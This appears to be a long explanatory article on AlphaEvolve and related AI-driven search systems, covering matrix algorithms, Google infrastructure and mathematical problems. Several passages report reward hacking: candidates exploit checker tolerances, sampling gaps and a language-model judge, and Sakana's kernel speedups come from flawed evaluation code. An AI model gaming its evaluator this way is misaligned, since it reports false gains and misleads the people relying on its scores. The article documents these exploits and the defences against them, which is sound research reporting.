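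Dumas and colleagues illustrate the idea in reverse with Strassen's algorithm, whose whole-number coefficients become complex after a change of coordinates that involves i, the square root of −1. AlphaEvolve's algorithm might therefore be a rational algorithm in unusual coordinates, and they found coordinates in which all its coefficients are rational. The same technique worked for the 63-multiplication algorithm for 3×4 and 4×7 matrices. The 96-multiplication algorithm in the table follows from the 48-multiplication one, so none of the 14 improvements now requires complex numbers.

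Applying the 48-multiplication algorithm recursively gives an exponent of about 2.7925, compared with 2.8074 for Strassen's method. For 1,024×1,024 matrices this saves about 10 percent of the multiplications, but the new algorithm needs more additions. For the version with 204 operations besides the 48 multiplications, *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* puts the total at about 7.38n^2.7925 operations for n×n matrices. A good version of Strassen's method takes about 5.73n^2.8074. By these estimates, the new algorithm does less arithmetic only when n exceeds roughly 24 million.

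Converting the matrices to special coordinates at the start, and the result back at the end, reduces the number of operations in both methods. The leading factors fall to 5.67 and 5, and the break-even size drops to about 4,500, not counting the conversions. The choice of coordinates also affects rounding errors. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (Dumas and colleagues, 2026) presents a variant that is more accurate but uses more operations than the most efficient version.

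### The search for 47

The online catalogue of records at Université de Lille still lists 48 as the lowest known number of multiplications for 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic. Epoch AI thinks 48 is unlikely to be the minimum, but nobody has found an algorithm that uses 47.

*Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (Agarwal, 2026) helps explain why small changes to known algorithms have not produced one. It studies Li, Wang and Hu's family of 48-multiplication algorithms, whose coefficients contain an adjustable number t. Agarwal checked all 4,096 equations with t left as a symbol, so the check is exact and covers every nonzero value of t. No two terms in these algorithms share a factor, so the flips described in the AlphaTensor section can't change them. A flip-graph search would first have to add a term.

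Agarwal proved that any algorithm shorter than the one with t = 2 must differ from it in at least 13 of the 48 terms. A search that replaces only a few terms at a time and never lets the total rise therefore can't get directly from this algorithm to one with 47 terms. The proof does not rule out finding a shorter algorithm from a different starting point.

For very large matrices, other methods have much lower exponents. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) covers an OpenAI method with an exponent of 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued in a November 2026 preprint that no lower exponent is possible, and released a partial machine-checked proof with it. If the argument holds, the long-standing conjecture that the exponent can be brought arbitrarily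 close to 2 is false. These results do not settle how many multiplications 4×4 matrices need, because an exponent only describes how the work grows with matrix size.

### Which parts of the system mattered

Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered by removing them one at a time and repeating the matrix search. In one version, the prompt always contained the original program, so improvements could not build on each other. In another, only the loss function could evolve. The remaining versions left out the extra context in the prompts, kept the prompt instructions fixed, or used only a small language model.

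Each removal made the results significantly worse, averaged over the matrix sizes and three runs. Removing evolution or context also worsened the results on a second problem, finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Evolving only the loss function is the closest of these tests to FunSearch, which evolves a single function, and the worse results suggest that being able to change several parts of a program together was useful. Stronger models helped AlphaEvolve, whereas larger models had not helped FunSearch, though AlphaEvolve also gives its models more context. None of the tests varied the evaluator, so they do not measure how much the rounding and the exact check contributed.

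## AlphaEvolve on Google's own systems: schedulers, kernels and circuits

AlphaEvolve's matrix algorithms are lists of numbers that anyone can check exactly. Novikov and colleagues also used the system on four parts of Google's computing infrastructure, where the results could not be verified this way. For example, no finite calculation can prove that a scheduling rule will waste less memory next month. The engineers instead limited what the search could change, ran tests and simulations, had experts review the winning candidate, and took measurements after deployment.

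### Ranking machines in a data centre

A system called Borg assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Each job needs some processor capacity and some memory. If a machine runs out of processor capacity but has memory free, it can't take more jobs and the memory is stranded. The problem resembles the bin packing that FunSearch was applied to, except that every item has two sizes.

AlphaEvolve could change only one function, starting from the one already in use. The function takes a job's requirements and a machine's free resources and returns a number. Borg then gives the job to the machine with the highest number, subject to some other objectives. The winning function is very short. If the job would use a fraction c of the machine's free processor capacity and a fraction m of its free memory, the score is

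−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

The last two terms add up to 2 when c equals m and to more when they differ, so lopsided use lowers the score. Here are the scores of three machines for a job that needs 4 cores and 16 GB of memory:

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.00 |
| B | 5 | 64 GB | 0.8 | 0.25 | −4.56 |
| C | 16 | 64 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.50 |

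Machine B ranks last because the job would leave it with one free core and 48 GB of free memory, and much of that memory might then be stranded. C ranks above A because C is emptier, which makes c + m smaller. Best fit would choose A instead.

Borg applies the function only to machines it has already determined can run the job, so even a function that returned random numbers would produce valid assignments, though wasteful ones. The evaluator only had to measure the waste, which it did by replaying past workloads from Google's data centres in a simulator.

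The engineers then tested the winner on recent workloads that the search had not used. It beat the existing function, so they deployed it in all the data centres. Measurements there agreed with the simulator and showed that the function recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources, capacity that would otherwise be stranded. By May 2025 it had been in use for more than a year. The engineers preferred it to a rule learned by deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and people could read and debug it.

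The deployment is important evidence because a search can exploit flaws in a simulator. A rule that depended on a flaw in Google's simulator would probably have lost its advantage on the real machines. Shen, Huang and Dong (2026), in *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, survey similar work on scheduling and on running AI models. They warn that evolved rules can overfit their evaluators, and note that several studies report reward hacking. Among the studies that scored candidates in simulators or test harnesses, they found that only the AlphaEvolve study reported deployment in production. The exact figure is harder to assess, because Novikov and colleagues don't explain how they estimated how much would otherwise have been stranded.

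FunSearch's Weibull rule did badly on lists unlike its training data. Google's function is also tailored to particular workloads, but those are the workloads it has to handle.

### Choosing tiles for matrix multiplication

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on an accelerator chip. The kernel in the second task multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini, Google's family of language models. It cuts large matrices into tiles that fit into the chip's fast memory. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip and the compiler, so engineers had written a rule for choosing it. AlphaEvolve could change this rule but not the code that multiplies the tiles.

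The kernel computes the same products whatever tile size the tiling rule chooses. If an entry of the answer is the sum of 4,096 products, for example, the kernel might add them in eight batches of 512 or sixteen batches of 256. The grouping can slightly change the rounding.

The evaluator measured the kernel's running time on real TPUs. The engineers collected realistic matrix shapes from the kernel's users, used half of them in the search and kept the other half to test the winning rule. AlphaEvolve's rule made the kernel 23 percent faster on average than the experts' rule, and Google now uses it in production. It shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent, which implies that this kernel had taken up roughly 5 percent of the training time. Novikov and colleagues don't give a separate speedup for the shapes they held back.

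They also report that the search took days, compared with months of manual engineering. In their announcement they put the manual effort at weeks, so the comparison is approximate.

### The price of restriction by construction

In both tasks, the engineers restricted the search space so that it contained no incorrect candidates. H, the set of incorrect candidates that pass, is then empty, so the evaluator needs no correctness test. FunSearch's skeleton did the same for cap sets. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* similarly describes the intended use as a search among candidates that all work correctly but differ in performance.

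The guarantee depends on the fixed code being correct. If Borg misidentified which machines could run a job, a scheduling rule could favour unsuitable ones.

Restricting the search also rules out some good ideas. The scheduling function can't delay a job or move one already running. The tiling rule can't replace ordinary matrix multiplication with a method like Strassen's, even if that would save time.

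In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write a compiler's rules for inlining, which means replacing a function call with a copy of the function's code. Inlining can make a program smaller if it lets the compiler delete the original function or simplify the copy. The compiler checks that a replacement is legal before it consults the rule, so any rule that works inside the compiler produces correct programs.

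In one version of the search, rules could use only 38 predefined measurements, such as how many times the program calls a function. After a day and a half, the best rule made a large Google search program 4.27 percent smaller than it was with the standard rule in LLVM, a widely used compiler project. In the other version, rules could examine the program's code directly, and the reduction was 5.23 percent after the same amount of time. Both versions guaranteed correct programs, so the difference comes from limiting the information rules could use, not from the guarantee.

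The extra freedom also meant that the second version started from a worse position and that more than 65 percent of its candidates were invalid. The invalid share fell to 13 percent when the language model wrote only the structure of each rule and a separate program tuned the numbers.

Good candidates can be hard to find even when correctness is guaranteed. When Chen and colleagues searched for inlining rules that made programs faster, the best rule after 60 rounds still produced programs 2.4 percent slower than LLVM's rule did. A newer language model, also starting from scratch, failed to beat LLVM's rule in about a week. It succeeded only when it started from the older model's best rule, and the final gain was 0.61 percent.

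### Removing bits from a circuit

In the third task, which gave the search more freedom, AlphaEvolve rewrote part of the Verilog code for an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit to reduce the circuit's area and power consumption. Verilog is a language for specifying hardware, and a careless edit could make the chip calculate incorrectly.

AlphaEvolve found a simple change that removed unnecessary bits. Suppose a circuit adds two 8-bit numbers and stores the result in 10 bits. The largest possible sum is 255 + 255 = 510, which fits into 9 bits, so the tenth is always zero and an engineer can remove it. Trying all 65,536 pairs of inputs would prove that the smaller circuit gives the same answers. For larger circuits, engineers often use software to prove logically that two versions give the same output for every input.

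Novikov and colleagues required the final proposal to pass "robust verification methods", and TPU designers confirmed that it was correct. The paper doesn't name the methods, so it is unclear whether they were a complete proof. Other design tools later found the same simplification independently. This is further evidence that the change was correct, but it also suggests that AlphaEvolve's edit made little difference to the finished chip.

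The change went into the design of an upcoming TPU. A year later, Novikov and colleagues quoted Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describing a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit design from AlphaEvolve in the next generation of TPUs. This may be a different circuit. Neither account includes figures for the area or power saved.

### Testing attention code against the original

Language models use attention to calculate how relevant the parts of a text are to one another. In the fourth task, AlphaEvolve worked on FlashAttention, a common fast implementation of attention, for one heavily used model running on GPUs. It edited the low-level code generated by Google's XLA compiler, which people normally read only for debugging.

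These edits could change the calculation itself, so the evaluator ran each candidate on random inputs and compared its outputs with those of the unmodified code. It scored candidates by running time. The attention kernel became 32 percent faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15 percent faster. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. Novikov and colleagues report deployment for the other three results but not for this one.

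A hypothetical shortcut shows why random tests weren't enough. Attention converts a list of scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Programs usually subtract the largest score from every score first, which prevents very large numbers without changing the weights. A candidate could save time by skipping the subtraction. Its outputs would match the reference if the random scores all lay between −6 and 6, but a single score of 100 would ruin the result because e¹⁰⁰ is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number. More random tests in the same range would not reveal the problem, but an expert who knows why programs subtract the largest score would notice that the step was missing.

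Engineers only need to review by hand the candidate they intend to use, and reviewing every one would take far too long. The automatic tests still have to be good enough to keep the search from spending all its time on incorrect candidates.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a later project, with the same division of work, that sped up two systems for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. For one system, the evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate, decrypted the answers and compared them with the expected ones. For the other, it used a hidden set of encrypted inputs with known outputs. Candidates that passed were scored on their speed on real TPUs.

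Within 24 hours, the search cut the time for the first system's main operation from 10 to 4 milliseconds. Two operations in the second system became 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast. The largest single gain came from deleting a conversion to 8-bit integers, which was unnecessary because the numbers always lie between 0 and 255 and their existing 16-bit format represents every whole number in that range exactly. A reviewer can check that this reasoning holds for all inputs, whereas tests cover only particular ones. A programmer reviews the best candidate before adding it to the library. Gorantala and colleagues would like to automate this review, but they describe checking that the two programs are equivalent as an unsolved research problem.

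### Later and outside evidence

Most of these figures come from Google, and outsiders can't inspect its data centres or training runs. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, repeated the scheduling and training figures when Google offered the system to selected customers, but gave no new measurements.

In their May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues also report that AlphaEvolve reduced write amplification in Google's Spanner database by 20 percent, so the database writes less data to storage for each request. AlphaEvolve also helped reduce the storage used by software by nearly 9 percent. That figure probably comes from Magellan, whose inlining rule made more than ten of Google's programs 8.79 percent smaller on average. However, Chen and colleagues report that a neural network already in use achieved 8.52 percent on the same programs, so the improvement on existing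 practice was small. The rule remained effective over time, with reductions of 5.75 to 5.95 percent on versions of the search program from four consecutive months.

Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) collects statements from early users. The payments company Klarna doubled the throughput of a training pipeline after a three-week search through nearly 6,000 programs. FM Logistic improved its warehouse routes by 10.4 percent. Oak Ridge National Laboratory used AlphaEvolve to optimise GPU kernels on its Frontier supercomputer and checked them against rules for numerical accuracy, but its statement does not include a speedup figure.

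Mitchell (2026) repeats many of these statements for the trade press in *Google Cloud makes AlphaEvolve generally available*. The statements suggest that engineers outside Google find the system useful, but they are not independent tests, since the customers measured their own gains and Google chose what to publish.

Customers write and run their own evaluators. According to a director at the software company JetBrains, "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision." Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that AlphaEvolve may exploit flaws in an evaluator, such as floating-point edge cases or leaked test data. Its recommended defences include hiding the scoring code from the language model, using fixed random seeds and testing winning programs on data the search has not used. Fixed seeds make scores repeatable, but they also let the search fit those particular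 inputs, so the final test on new data is essential.

Google's advice on correctness is less consistent. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* recommends a hard gate, where a wrong candidate fails however fast it is. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit, such as 0.8 for passing four tests out of five, to help guide the search. If the evaluator adds partial credit to a reward for speed, a wrong program can outscore a correct one. For example, if the score is the share of tests passed plus the speedup, a correct program that runs twice as fast as the original scores 1 + 2 = 3, while a program that fails one test in five but runs three times as fast scores 0.8 + 3 = 3.8. AlphaTensor's reward avoided this problem by giving partial credit only to unfinished games, which always scored below finished ones.

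## AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems: new results and exploited checkers

In November 2025, Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner published the results of trying AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. They described their failures as well as their records, including several runs in which AlphaEvolve got high scores by exploiting mistakes in the evaluator. For some problems, they then corrected the evaluator and searched again.

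### What the counts mean

According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems and matched it for 36. That leaves 8 on which it did worse.

The 36 matches include problems for which mathematicians had already proved the best value, so no search could improve on it. One is the Hausdorff–Young inequality, which compares the size of a function with the size of its Fourier transform. The best function is a bell curve, and AlphaEvolve proposed it within two rounds, probably because the language model recognised the problem. The matches also include well-known conjectures, such as Sendov's conjecture about the roots of polynomials. AlphaEvolve found the standard extreme examples for these but no counterexample, which does not prove the conjectures.

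The results also depended on advice from the researchers. One task was to write a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which certain sums never go above 2 or below −2. AlphaEvolve reached a length of 200 by itself, and 380 after a hint about the kind of sequence to try. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert in the problem.

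Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months. AlphaEvolve's advantage was speed, since setting up a problem usually took at most a few hours.

### Search mode and generalizer mode

The researchers used AlphaEvolve in two ways. In search mode, as in the matrix work, each candidate is a search program with a time limit, such as 100 seconds. The program starts from the best construction found so far, tries to improve it, and is scored on the best object it finds. One call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of constructions. The evolved programs are often hard to understand, but anyone can still study and check the final object.

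In generalizer mode, a program must solve the problem for every size n, and the evaluator averages its scores over a range of sizes. This is harder, but it can reveal a pattern that people can then prove.

AlphaEvolve's results on a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad depended on which grid sizes the evaluator tested. The task is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on an n by n grid so that each row and column has exactly one uncovered square. A simple method needs 2n − 2 tiles. When n is a perfect square, the minimum is n + 2√n − 3, so a 36 by 36 grid needs 45 tiles instead of 70. AlphaEvolve was prompted to find a method that worked for all n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. It found the best tiling for every perfect square, and its results for other sizes were inconsistent.

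Even correct scores can suggest a false pattern. In another experiment, AlphaEvolve searched for a set of N numbers, modulo a prime, with few different sums and few different products. A standard construction gives about N^1.5 of each. For primes near a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better. After analysing its method, the researchers concluded that the advantage came from the relatively small size of the sets and would become negligible for much larger primes. The evaluator had counted correctly, but it could not test sets large enough to show this.

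### Points almost on top of each other

Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. The researchers used AlphaEvolve to look for a counterexample, a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at exactly the same distance from it. Their first checker accepted distances as equal if they agreed to a high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve placed many of the vertices so close together that the checker accepted their distances as equal.

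A hexagon is enough to show how this works. Take an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1 and cut a tiny equilateral triangle of side s off each corner. The result is a convex hexagon with three long sides and three sides of length s. From any vertex, the distances to the four vertices at the other two corners are approximately

1 − 2s, 1 − 1.5s, 1 − 1.5s and 1 − s.

If s is 10⁻⁷, these distances differ by at most about 10⁻⁷. A checker with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would therefore report a counterexample to Erdős's question, although the distances are not equal. As with the approximate matrix algorithms, a stricter tolerance would not help.

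Georgiev and colleagues changed the score. They rescaled each polygon so that its greatest width was 1, measured how far the four distances were from equal, and divided this error by the square of the shortest side. In the hexagon, the distances differ from their average by up to about s/2. Dividing by s² gives 1/(2s), so the error now grows as the points move together:

| Shortest side s | Error before division | Error after division by s² |
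|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 0.07 | about 5 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | about 500 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | about 5,000,000 |

Dividing by s alone would give about 1/2 however close the points were, so it would not discourage crowding. (The published formula uses a ratio that is 1 when the distances match exactly. The figures here subtract that 1 so that a perfect match gives 0.)

With the new score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has at least three others at the same distance from it, which mathematicians already knew was possible, but it found none with four. A polygon with a very low error would still have needed an exact proof, because the new score only removes the reward for crowding the points.

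### Errors between the sample points

Some evaluators checked a condition only at selected points, on the assumption that it held in between. The clearest example concerns triangles in large graphs. A graph's edge density is the share of pairs of vertices that are joined, and its triangle density is the share of triples in which all three pairs are joined. Alexander Razborov had proved the lowest possible triangle density for each edge density, and the researchers wanted to see whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover this curve.

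Each program returned 100 lists of numbers. The evaluator turned each list into a graph-like object, calculated its two densities and plotted them as a point. It then joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which the search had to minimise.

The area soon fell below the area under Razborov's curve, which should have been impossible. The curve is a series of arches, and a straight line between the two ends of an arch runs underneath it. AlphaEvolve had placed its points so that the lines between them cut off as much of the arches as possible.

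The first arch runs from edge density 1/2, where a graph can have no triangles, to edge density 2/3, where the lowest triangle density is 2/9. Halfway along, the straight line between these endpoints gives a triangle density of 0.111, but the minimum from Razborov's formula is 0.119. The area under the line is 0.0185, compared with 0.0194 under the arch. The error comes from assuming that graphs exist all along the line, when the only genuine ones are at its ends.

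The repair used a worst-case bound. As the edge density rises, the minimum triangle density never falls, and it rises at most three times as fast as the edge density. A graph with edge density ρ and triangle density t therefore guarantees that the minimum is

- at most t for every edge density below ρ, and
- at most t + 3(ρ′ − ρ) for any higher edge density ρ′.

The new evaluator measured the area under the lowest of these guaranteed bounds. With only the two endpoints, the value halfway between them rises from 0.111 to 0.222 and the area from 0.0185 to 0.0288. The search can reduce the area only by supplying more graphs with few triangles. After this change, AlphaEvolve's points converged to Razborov's curve.

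The researchers had prompted AlphaEvolve only for lists of numbers, without mentioning graphs or triangles, so it found the exploit using little more than the score. They noticed the exploit because they already knew the right answer. If the problem had been open, they could have mistaken an area a few percent too small for a discovery.

They had met a similar exploit in the first problem they tried. The problem concerned how much a function must overlap with shifted copies of itself, and the score was a ratio that mathematicians had proved could never exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the necessary integrals from the function's values at a limited number of points. A function that changes sharply between those points can make the estimate badly wrong. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function and an impossibly high score.

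Georgiev and colleagues did not return to this problem, but they say they would now allow only step functions with fixed step widths. The integral of such a function depends only on the heights of its steps, so AlphaEvolve would have nothing to exploit between the sample points. They used step functions for several related problems, where AlphaEvolve improved the published bounds. On one of these, it beat the previous record with a few dollars' worth of calls to a cheap language model.

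An unexpected result can also reveal a mistake by the researchers. In one experiment, they thought they knew every inequality of a certain form that relates a polynomial's roots to the roots of its derivative. They asked AlphaEvolve to find polynomials that violated the other inequalities of that form, but it found no counterexamples to some of them. By studying the polynomials it produced, they realised that they had overlooked a consequence of requiring the roots to add up to zero. They conjectured two stronger inequalities, which the mathematician Tang later proved.

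### Language models as part of the check

The researchers also tried evaluators that contained a language model. In one game, evolved programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function and could send simple questions to a cheap model that had access to it. The programs evolved to phrase questions in ways that sometimes led the model to reveal the function. The researchers blocked this by accepting only "yes" or "no" and treating any other reply as "yes". The model still often gave wrong answers, so the scores remained unreliable.

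In a logic-puzzle task scored through a cheap language model, the evolved programs eventually got a perfect score by manipulating that model.

Worst-case bounds are hard to apply to a language model's answers. The researchers could prove a limit on how fast a triangle density can rise, but they had no comparable limit on how wrong a model's answer might be.

### Counting only what can be proved

The moving-sofa problem is to find the largest flat shape that can pass round a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. Jineon Baek proved that the answer is a shape designed by Joseph Gerver, with an area of about 2.2195. AlphaEvolve proposed a path, a sequence of shifts and turns. The evaluator then worked out the largest sofa that could follow this path by starting with a shape that filled the corridor and removing every point that left the corridor along the way.

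If the evaluator checked only the positions listed in the path, part of the sofa could cut through the inner corner while moving from one position to the next. The researchers therefore counted only area they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout the movement.

Such a proof can work as follows. Suppose the sofa turns by 0.001 radians between two checked positions, and one of its points is 2 units from the centre of rotation. The point moves 0.002 units, so it is always within 0.001 units of its position at one of the checks. If it is at least 0.001 units from every wall at both checks, it can't cross a wall in between. This rule also rejects some points that stay inside, so the score may be too low but never too high.

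With this conservative scoring, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02 percent of Gerver's sofa. For a corridor with both left and right turns, it came within 1.5 percent of the best known shape. The researchers then tried a three-dimensional corridor with two turns in different planes, for which they estimated the volumes of two earlier designs at 1.74 and 1.77. AlphaEvolve's design has a proven volume of at least 1.81 and an estimated volume of 1.84.

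Other evaluators needed different restrictions. One problem asks how many infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch one another. Two cylinders of radius 1 touch when their central lines are exactly 2 apart. If the lines are nearly parallel, small rounding errors can greatly distort the calculated distance, so the researchers required all the contacts to lie within a cube of side 100. AlphaEvolve then took two hours to find an arrangement of seven cylinders with a total error of about 10⁻²³. For eight cylinders, the error never fell below 0.003. These results fit a count of the equations, since seven cylinders have 22 adjustable quantities and 21 contact conditions, while eight have 26 quantities and 28 conditions.

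Exact arithmetic avoids rounding. In one problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, the researchers compared a fast checker that used floating-point numbers with a slower but more reliable one that used exact fractions. In another, which counts how often points lie on lines, they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This makes the check exact, but the search can't find arrangements of points and lines that are impossible under these restrictions.

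An approximate solution is still useful if a theorem guarantees an exact one nearby. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres that touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. The arrangement's numerical error was below 10⁻²⁰, small enough for the researchers to prove that they could turn it into an exact solution.

They did not do this for spherical designs, which are sets of points on a sphere whose average matches that of the whole sphere for every polynomial up to a given degree. AlphaEvolve found smaller designs than any in the published tables, including one with 198 points for polynomials up to degree 19. But the checker accepted any error below 10⁻⁸, and the researchers left it to future work to prove that exact designs exist nearby. These results are therefore less secure than the others:

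| Problem | Previous record | AlphaEvolve | Basis for accepting the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a 64 by 64 grid with no isosceles triangle | 110 | 112 | Squared distances are whole numbers, so the check can be exact |
| Lower bound for a network routing problem | 1.1 | 1.119 | The evaluator tries all 32,768 cases |
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | Tiny numerical error, then a proof |
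| Volume of a three-dimensional sofa | about 1.77 | at least 1.81 | A proven lower bound |
| Spherical designs of degrees 19 and 21 | larger designs | 198 and 234 points | Error below 10⁻⁸, without a proof |

For months, other methods had failed to produce the grid result. Researchers using an earlier AI system had guessed that 112 points were possible but found only 110. AlphaEvolve found the grid result in a few days, with advice about the probable symmetry of the solution.

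Bérczi (2026) took a similar approach to closing loopholes when he used AlphaEvolve on three open conjectures about graphs, grids of symbols and collections of vectors in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*. He ran about ten short experiments on each conjecture instead of one long one, and closed loopholes and improved the tests between them. In all three problems, the labels attached to an object should not affect the answer, but a program could still do well by relying on the particular labels in the tests. The evaluator therefore scrambled the labels several times and usually kept the worst score. With this rule, a program that succeeds on four labellings and fails on a fifth scores zero instead of its average of 80 percent.

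Bérczi treats the evaluator as the mathematical statement of the problem and says it must stay fixed during a run. Changing the evaluator between runs changes the problem, so scores from before and after a repair are not directly comparable.

### From a construction to a proof

An evaluator can test a general construction only at particular sizes, so the other sizes require a proof. The work on Kakeya sets shows what such a proof can involve. Arithmetic modulo a prime p has p numbers, so three-dimensional space over these numbers has p³ points. A Kakeya set in this space contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to make the set as small as possible.

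The researchers used generalizer mode and scored each program by the average size of its sets for many large primes, relative to the whole space. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a construction with

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points in the space, and for p = 13 it is 697 of 2,197. For any one prime, a computer can list the points and check that every direction has its line. But there are infinitely many such primes, so no set of tests could prove that the construction always works.

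The researchers gave AlphaEvolve's program to Deep Think, a version of Google's Gemini designed for long reasoning. It produced the formula for the size of the set and a proof that the construction was correct. Comparing the formula with the actual sizes for several primes gave the researchers some confidence in the proof, but an incorrect proof can lead to a correct formula. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, then turned the argument into a formal proof that a computer could check for all the primes at once.

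The new bound only slightly improved on the best earlier one, which had the same p³ and p² terms, followed by an error term that grew in proportion to p.

The full pipeline worked only because the three-dimensional proof was long but elementary. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. The proof also gave only an approximate formula for the size of the sets, so the researchers could not compare it with their computed sizes. They had to check the proof by hand, and did the same in five dimensions. The four-dimensional construction was very similar to one that Boris Bukh and Ting-Wei Chao had already published.

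People contributed more to the work on Nikodym sets, which are closely related to Kakeya sets. AlphaEvolve built one from complicated surfaces that Deep Think had difficulty analysing. The researchers replaced these with simpler surfaces, added random choices and obtained a construction better than both AlphaEvolve's and the previous best. Tao proved the result in a separate paper.

Quanta Magazine describes a later discovery that also came from reading an evolved program. In October 2025, Jordan Ellenberg, Geordie Williamson and three other mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to look for pairs of permutations with a large "d-invariant", a measure of how complicated the set of permutations between them is. The resulting program had about 50 lines, but Ellenberg noticed that it shrank to about five when the number of items was a power of two. By analysing this short version, the mathematicians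 found that the permutations between each pair formed a high-dimensional cube, a structure they had not asked AlphaEvolve to look for or included in its score.

### Making the checker faster

*AI as a research partner* (Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, 2025) describes a project that aimed to prove limits on what efficient algorithms can do. In it, AlphaEvolve improved the checker itself.

In one of the problems, MAX-4-CUT, the goal is to divide the nodes of a network into four groups so that as many connections as possible run between different groups. Finding the best division is NP-hard, so people settle for algorithms that guarantee a result close to the best. To prove limits on how close an efficient algorithm can get, researchers use a gadget, a small network that translates part of a problem already known to be hard into part of this one. A valid gadget, combined with existing theorems,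 certifies a limit for networks of every size, and better gadgets give stronger limits.

AlphaEvolve found a 19-node gadget in which some connections weigh up to 1,429 times as much as others. The gadget proves that it is NP-hard to guarantee a result within a factor of 0.987 of the best. The previous limit was 0.9883. In related work on random networks, AlphaEvolve found special graphs with up to 163 nodes. Earlier computer searches had stopped at 10. Together with a new algorithm developed without AI, these graphs made the upper and lower limits for that problem agree to within the third decimal place.

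Checking gadgets was slow because the original checker used brute force, and there are 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion, ways to assign 19 nodes to four labelled groups. AlphaEvolve wrote a checker that was 10,000 times as fast. The new checker used branch and bound, which skips a whole set of possibilities once it has shown that none of them can affect the answer. The extra speed allowed the search to explore much larger gadgets.

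The faster checker could also have accepted an invalid gadget by skipping a possibility that ruled it out, and the search might then have favoured others with the same flaw. Nagda and colleagues therefore rechecked the final gadgets with the original brute-force algorithm. A bug in the fast version could still have wasted computing time or made the search miss a good gadget, but it could not have produced a false theorem unless the original checker made the same mistake.

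## Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer: speedups that came from the evaluation code

On 20 February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI released the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes GPU kernels by evolutionary search with language models. Sakana claimed that the system's kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the same operations in PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. Within days, programmers outside the company traced one of the largest speedups to a flaw in the evaluation code.

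### From PyTorch code to an archive of kernels

PyTorch already includes fast kernels for standard operations, many written by Nvidia. But it usually runs a separate kernel for each operation, which reads its input from the GPU's main memory and writes its result back. A custom kernel can combine several operations and skip some of these transfers, so real speedups are often possible.

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) describes how the system searches for speedups. A language model rewrites the PyTorch code for a task as a function with explicit inputs, then translates the function into CUDA. The harness runs the translation and checks that its output matches PyTorch's within a small numerical tolerance. If the kernel fails, the model receives a summary of the error and tries again, up to ten times. For 229 of the 250 tasks, at least one of the models tested succeeded.

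The working kernel then becomes the starting point for a ten-round evolutionary search. In each round, a group of language models proposes four new kernels. The prompt contains up to five earlier kernels that passed the correctness test, sorted from slowest to fastest. The search produces about 40 kernels per task at a cost of roughly $15, and even one this short can find an exploit.

The system stores its kernels in an archive and uses the most relevant ones as examples when it works on new tasks, so an exploit found on one task can spread to others. The archive grew to 30,615 kernels, of which the harness marked 17,481 as correct. Sakana released the archive publicly, partly as training data for other models.

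The 250 tasks came from KernelBench, a public benchmark with 100 single operations, 100 short combinations of operations and 50 larger neural networks. A kernel's speedup is PyTorch's running time divided by the kernel's. On an Nvidia H100, Sakana's best kernels ran at least as fast as PyTorch on 186 tasks. The median speedup was 1.52 on those tasks and 1.34 on all 250.

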